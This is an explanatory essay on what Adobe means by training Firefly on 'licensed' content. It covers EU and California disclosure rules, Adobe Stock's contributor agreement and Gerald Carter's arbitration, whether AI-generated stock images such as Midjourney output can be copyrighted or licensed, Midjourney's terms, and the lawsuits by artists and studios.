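Adobe lost no points for leaving Adobe Stock unnamed. It scored 9.09% for completeness in this section, which matches 8 points out of 88 under the weights in the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*. It earned all eight points for the simple boxes it had filled in, and none of the 80 for describing its other private datasets, because it gave no description.

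Adobe did better than most. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the average grades across 38 forms were mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gave Midjourney a D and a D+. When asked which websites it had crawled most, Midjourney answered ".com, .org, and .net" in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

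But a developer that licenses its data has less to disclose. Blankvoort and colleagues made this point about Bria AI, which also trains image generators on licensed pictures and gets high grades. A high grade can therefore reflect how little the Commission asks about licensed data.

The scoring also can't establish whether the answers are true. The AI Accountability Lab assumes that an entry is correct unless something else on the form contradicts it. Its evaluators had no access to the training set, so Adobe's 98.77% for correctness means only that they found almost nothing wrong in the form itself. A developer could leave out a dataset and still get a high score if the rest of the form was complete and consistent. EU regulators can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply, but the European Commission has ruled out checking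 whether a developer used particular works.

### California's disclosure law

California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians, so it covers the first Firefly models. According to the law firm Goodwin, developers must post a summary of their training data on their websites, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, whether the data is copyrighted, licensed or in the public domain, when they collected it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law would require Adobe to say more about the source of its licensed pictures than it did on the EU forms. It is less clear whether an AI-generated stock image counts as synthetic data.

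The law requires only "high-level" information, doesn't define the term, and has no compliance mechanism, according to Conventus Law. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation*, updated in January 2026, gives only a general description and names no datasets. Midjourney says it trains on billions of items from the public web, third parties, its users and its own models, and that some of the material may be copyrighted and used under fair use.

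Adobe's list of AI documents, updated on 6 September 2026, links to both EU forms but not to any disclosure under AB 2013, and none appears in web searches.

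## What "licensed" covers when the image was made by AI

Suppose a contributor uses Midjourney to make a picture of an abandoned hospital and uploads it to Adobe Stock. Adobe approves it and later trains Firefly on it. Adobe counts the picture as licensed, and the contributor did agree to a licence. But Midjourney sets its own terms for its users, and its model was trained on the work of photographers and artists who were not party to that licence. It is also doubtful whether the picture has a copyright that anyone could license.

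### The contributor's agreement with Adobe

Everyone who uploads to Adobe Stock accepts a contributor agreement. The June 2024 version gives Adobe a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use, copy and modify each work for listed purposes (Adobe, 2024). Most concern running the marketplace and selling the work, but one is "developing new features and services". Adobe tells contributors that its existing terms permit it to train Firefly, and it has relied on this phrase in a dispute with one contributor.

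The phrase was already in Adobe's July 2016 agreement (Adobe, 2016), long before Firefly, so Adobe didn't add it when it started building image generators. But a photographer who accepted the agreement then could hardly have been thinking of image generators.

The agreement doesn't mention AI training. On 12 June 2024 a contributor pointed this out on Adobe's forum and asked how to refuse (ivank11134774, 2024, *Firefly training on contributor images?*). Forum volunteers answered that the only way was to close the account. Six days later Adobe introduced a new version, which doesn't mention AI either.

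Closing an account may not help with pictures Adobe has already used. Under the agreement, licences Adobe received before a work was removed remain in force. Contributors must also give 90 days' notice before removing more than 100 items or 10% of their work, whichever is greater, within a 90-day period. Rob Dobi, a photographer with work on Adobe Stock, asked in 2023 whether removing old pictures would make any difference once the model had been trained, and said Adobe didn't answer such questions.

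Adobe had supported an opt-out in its answers to the Senate, where Rao recommended a "Do Not Train" tag that artists could use to keep their work out of training sets. When Senator Tillis asked why Adobe had adopted "an opt-in approach", Rao explained the thinking behind Firefly without correcting the description. Contributors had agreed to sell pictures through Adobe, but many of them didn't regard that as opting in to AI training.

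Several Adobe Stock contributors complained to VentureBeat in June 2023. Dean Samed, a British digital artist with more than 2,000 images on Adobe Stock, didn't recall any notice that Adobe was training a model. He accepted that Adobe might be within its legal rights but thought it neither ethical nor fair. Eric Urquhart, an artist at an animation studio, objected to Adobe calling Firefly "ethical" AI. The contributors wanted advance notice and a chance to opt out. Adobe replied that it was listening to the community and repeated its promise to pay creators after the beta, but didn't address consent.

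Lawyers gave the contributors little hope. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, said that Adobe's terms tend to be very broad and that people don't read them. Nathaniel Bach, an entertainment lawyer, was less definite. He said that when courts had to decide whether old contracts covered new media such as DVDs and streaming, the answers depended on how broad the wording was and how much time had passed. Adobe's wording is broad, but it appears in a list that is mostly about running a marketplace, so contributors have at least an argument.

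### Gerald Carter's arbitration

Gerald Carter tried that argument against Adobe and lost. He founded Diversity Photos, an archive of nearly 12,000 images, and signed up with Adobe in 2018. PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) gives his account of the dispute. Adobe didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Carter asked Adobe in June 2023 to leave the archive out of its training data. In October Adobe replied that the 2018 agreement allowed the training, and confirmed that it had used the pictures in at least two AI models. It offered a bonus of $1,173.93, about ten cents a picture, which Carter refused. Carter had been licensing the archive to companies that wanted to test AI models for bias, and a one-year licence could bring in hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the petition *Adobe Used Creator Work to Train AI Without Consent*, Carter explains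 that a picture loses its value as an independent test once it becomes training data.

Carter reads the clause as allowing new features only if they promote the contributor's work. The June 2018 wording doesn't support this well, because Adobe (2018) lists new features as a separate purpose. The 2016 agreement fits Carter's reading better, because the phrase appears there under the heading "License We Need to Promote Your Work". By June 2018 Adobe had changed the heading to "Licenses for Adobe".

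The arbitrator ruled for Adobe on every claim except negligence, which Carter dropped because the arbitrator would have charged $24,000 just to consider whether Adobe had to cover the fees. The negligence claim was that Adobe had displayed the archive without watermarks, allowing Midjourney and others to train on it too. In November 2025 Carter received Adobe's petition asking a court to confirm the award, and by March 2026 Carter was asking the court to throw it out.

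The award is limited evidence that the clause covers AI training. One arbitrator's decision doesn't bind courts in other cases, and according to Carter, the two sides never exchanged documents.

The contributor with the hospital picture would have a harder time complaining than Carter. Someone who uploads an AI-generated image knows that image generators exist, and after March 2023 probably knew about Firefly as well. Adobe very likely had this person's permission, but the value of that permission depends on what rights the contributor had in the image.

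### Whether there is a copyright to license

US copyright protects only what humans create. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works made purely by AI, and the Supreme Court left that policy in place in March 2026 by declining to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). That doesn't mean the Court endorsed the lower court's ruling. Stephen Thaler had also named an AI system as the only author of his picture, so the case doesn't settle much for people who write elaborate prompts or rework AI images by hand.

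Adobe had told the Senate much the same in 2023. Rao gave the example of a prompt for a cat driving a car through the desert. Copyright covers the expression of an idea, and the prompt is only the idea. The model determines whether the cat is a Siamese or a tabby, whether the car is a convertible or a pickup truck, and how many cactuses appear. Rao concluded that AI output "may not be copyrightable", though anything an artist adds to it afterwards should be. Rao also thought that prompts might one day become detailed enough to count as expression. In its generative AI terms, Adobe also warns users that their output may not be protectable.

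The hospital picture probably has no copyright in the United States if the contributor uploaded it exactly as Midjourney produced it. If the contributor repainted the windows and added a figure in the doorway, those changes may be protected by copyright. Adobe's AI label covers both cases, so Adobe can't use it to tell them apart.

This makes "licensed" an odd word for the unedited picture, because nobody needs a copyright licence to copy something that has no copyright. The agreement still gives Adobe the file and the contributor's promises about it, but legally the picture is closer to the public domain. It doesn't quite fit Adobe's description of that category either, because this picture never had a copyright and Adobe describes content whose copyright has expired.

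The lack of copyright makes it hard for the contributor or Midjourney to sue Adobe for copying the raw picture, but it doesn't affect the rights in older works that the picture might resemble. If Midjourney had put a recognisable film character in the hospital corridor, the studio would still own the character. The law may also differ in other countries, and Adobe tells its business customers that ownership of a Firefly image depends on local law.

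None of this is much comfort to the artists whose pictures trained Midjourney. They object that a company used their work without asking, and their objection would be the same whether or not the output was copyrighted. They might even find the lack of copyright worse, because a generator trained on protected work has produced pictures that anyone may copy for free.

### Midjourney's terms

In 2024 The Decoder wrote that Adobe's training theoretically broke Midjourney's terms of service, which it said prohibit using the generator's images to train AI models. The terms that took effect on 28 August 2022, which Heidorn reproduces in full in *Are you looking for a history of the Midjourney Terms of Service?*, contain no such ban. They forbid using the service for "competitive research" and reverse engineering the service or its images. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27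 May 2026, replace the ban on competitive research with a ban on using the service to develop or offer competing products, but still don't mention training on the images.

The Decoder may have relied on a version from the years between, or it may have read the rule about competition as a ban on training. That reading could apply to a company that generates pictures to build a rival model, but it doesn't fit a contributor who makes a hospital picture to sell as stock, because the contributor isn't building a model. Midjourney could also argue that training on its images is a kind of reverse engineering, but that argument seems weak when the images are mixed with hundreds of millions of others.

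Midjourney's terms probably didn't bind Adobe anyway. They are a contract between Midjourney and its customer, and both versions take effect when Midjourney shows them to someone who then uses the service or receives or distributes its images. Adobe received the images from contributors, and nobody had to show it the terms. Any claim Midjourney had would be against the contributor.

Even a claim under Midjourney's terms of use might be weak. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that AI companies can enforce restrictions on how people use output. Without a copyright in the picture, Midjourney has to rely on the contract, and a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it.

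Adobe's generative AI terms expressly bar users from training any AI system on Firefly's output, or letting others do so. This is the rule that The Decoder thought Midjourney had. Training on a competitor's images while forbidding competitors to train on yours is hard to defend as fair, though it involves no legal contradiction.

Images made by people who hadn't paid for Midjourney raise a more practical problem. Under the 2022 terms, paying members owned their images, while everyone else got only a licence for noncommercial use. Under a later version, quoted in the forum thread *Can I use the images generated by Midjourney in my project?*, unpaid users didn't own what they made. Midjourney dropped the rules for unpaid members in December 2023, after ending its free trials, according to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney ceases free trials as it unveils subscription plans*. Anyone who sold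 a trial image through Adobe Stock before then was breaking Midjourney's terms, and a moderator couldn't have known this from the picture.

Adobe deals with rights problems through its contributor agreement. Contributors warrant that they hold the necessary rights to their work and that it doesn't infringe anyone else's, and they agree to cover Adobe's losses and legal fees if a claim arises from it.

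A contributor who took the photograph can usually make that promise honestly, but a Midjourney user has much less basis for it. In 2022 Midjourney supplied its images "as is", without any warranty that they didn't infringe, and warned that they might be "unintentionally similar to copyright protected material". So the contributor gave Adobe an assurance that Midjourney had refused to give. The 2026 terms also require users to cover Midjourney's losses from third-party claims. A person who earns a few dollars from the hospital picture could in theory owe money to both companies.

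Such promises can also be false without AI. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* (Stanford Fair Use, 2026), three contributors uploaded hundreds of a photographer's pictures to a stock site without permission, and the site licensed many of them to customers before the photographer's lawyer intervened. The photographer could recognise the pictures, but an artist whose work helped train Midjourney usually has no such evidence.

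### The artists whose work trained Midjourney

Courts haven't yet decided whether Midjourney needed those artists' permission. The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and DeviantArt in January 2023, and Runway is now a defendant too. All four companies face copyright claims, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the US law on trademarks and false endorsement. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

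Film studios have also sued Midjourney. Disney and Universal filed suit on 11 June 2025 and Warner Bros. on 4 September, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. The studios point to Midjourney's convincing copies of characters from franchises such as Star Wars. Midjourney answered that its model learns patterns and techniques from training pictures as any artist would, and that the company can't actively police tens of millions of users, Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports.

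The two suits are now one case. Midjourney has asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in October.

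On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts every image and video, with captions, that it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney released version 4 in November 2022, so the handover should cover the models behind most of the Midjourney pictures that reached Adobe Stock before Firefly's commercial release. But an illustrator who wants to know whether Midjourney used their work can't check the data, and Midjourney's public disclosures are of little help. In December 2025 Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires its data.

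A loss for Midjourney wouldn't automatically make Adobe liable. To decide whether the hospital picture infringes copyright, a US court would compare it with the photograph it allegedly copied. If the two were too similar, the contributor's permission would be no defence for Adobe. Adobe could still argue that training on the picture was fair use, and could try to recover its costs from the contributor. If the picture shared only its gloomy light and peeling paint with a photographer's work, it probably wouldn't infringe, because copyright doesn't protect a style.

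Rao told the Senate that this left artists exposed, and asked Congress for a new right against people who use AI to impersonate an artist's work or style. The proposal covers only intentional, commercial impersonation. In the hospital example, the contributor may never have heard of the photographer, and Adobe only trained on what the contributor sent. A style could pass from a photographer to Midjourney and then to Firefly without anyone intending to imitate it.

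It is hard to judge from Firefly's output how much of a style survives that route. Dobi, who has photographed abandoned buildings for 20 years, told VentureBeat about Firefly pictures that could have passed for Dobi's own. But Firefly may have learned directly from Dobi's photographs, which were on Adobe Stock, or from other photographers' pictures of ruins. One Midjourney picture among hundreds of millions can't have much influence on a model, but thousands in a similar style might.

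### Four claims behind one word

Adobe's statement that it trained Firefly on licensed content could mean that it had a contract for each picture. It did have one for the hospital picture. The contract was broad, and Adobe offered no way to opt out, but the contributor accepted it and chose to upload. Adobe would have had the contract even if the contributor had lied about holding the rights, so a contract alone doesn't guarantee that the contributor held them.

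"Licensed" also correctly implies that Adobe itself didn't scrape the hospital picture from the web. But Midjourney says that its training data includes material from the public web, so some of what Firefly learns from the picture may come from scraped photographs, and Adobe would then benefit in part from scraping it didn't do.

A business customer would mainly want to know whether Firefly's images are legally safe to use. They probably are, as far as the hospital picture is concerned, and Rebecca Tushnet took a similar view of the AI images as a whole. The indemnity gives some customers further protection. Legal safety is also the claim closest to what Adobe means by "commercially safe", which is that Firefly is designed to reduce the risk of problems such as copyright infringement.

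Many artists would understand "licensed" to mean that everyone whose work went into Firefly had agreed. The hospital picture is licensed in that sense only if Midjourney had permission from the people whose pictures it trained on, and the artists suing it say it didn't. Neither the contributor nor Midjourney could agree on those people's behalf. If the courts decide that Midjourney's training was fair use, the company will have been allowed to use the pictures without their consent.
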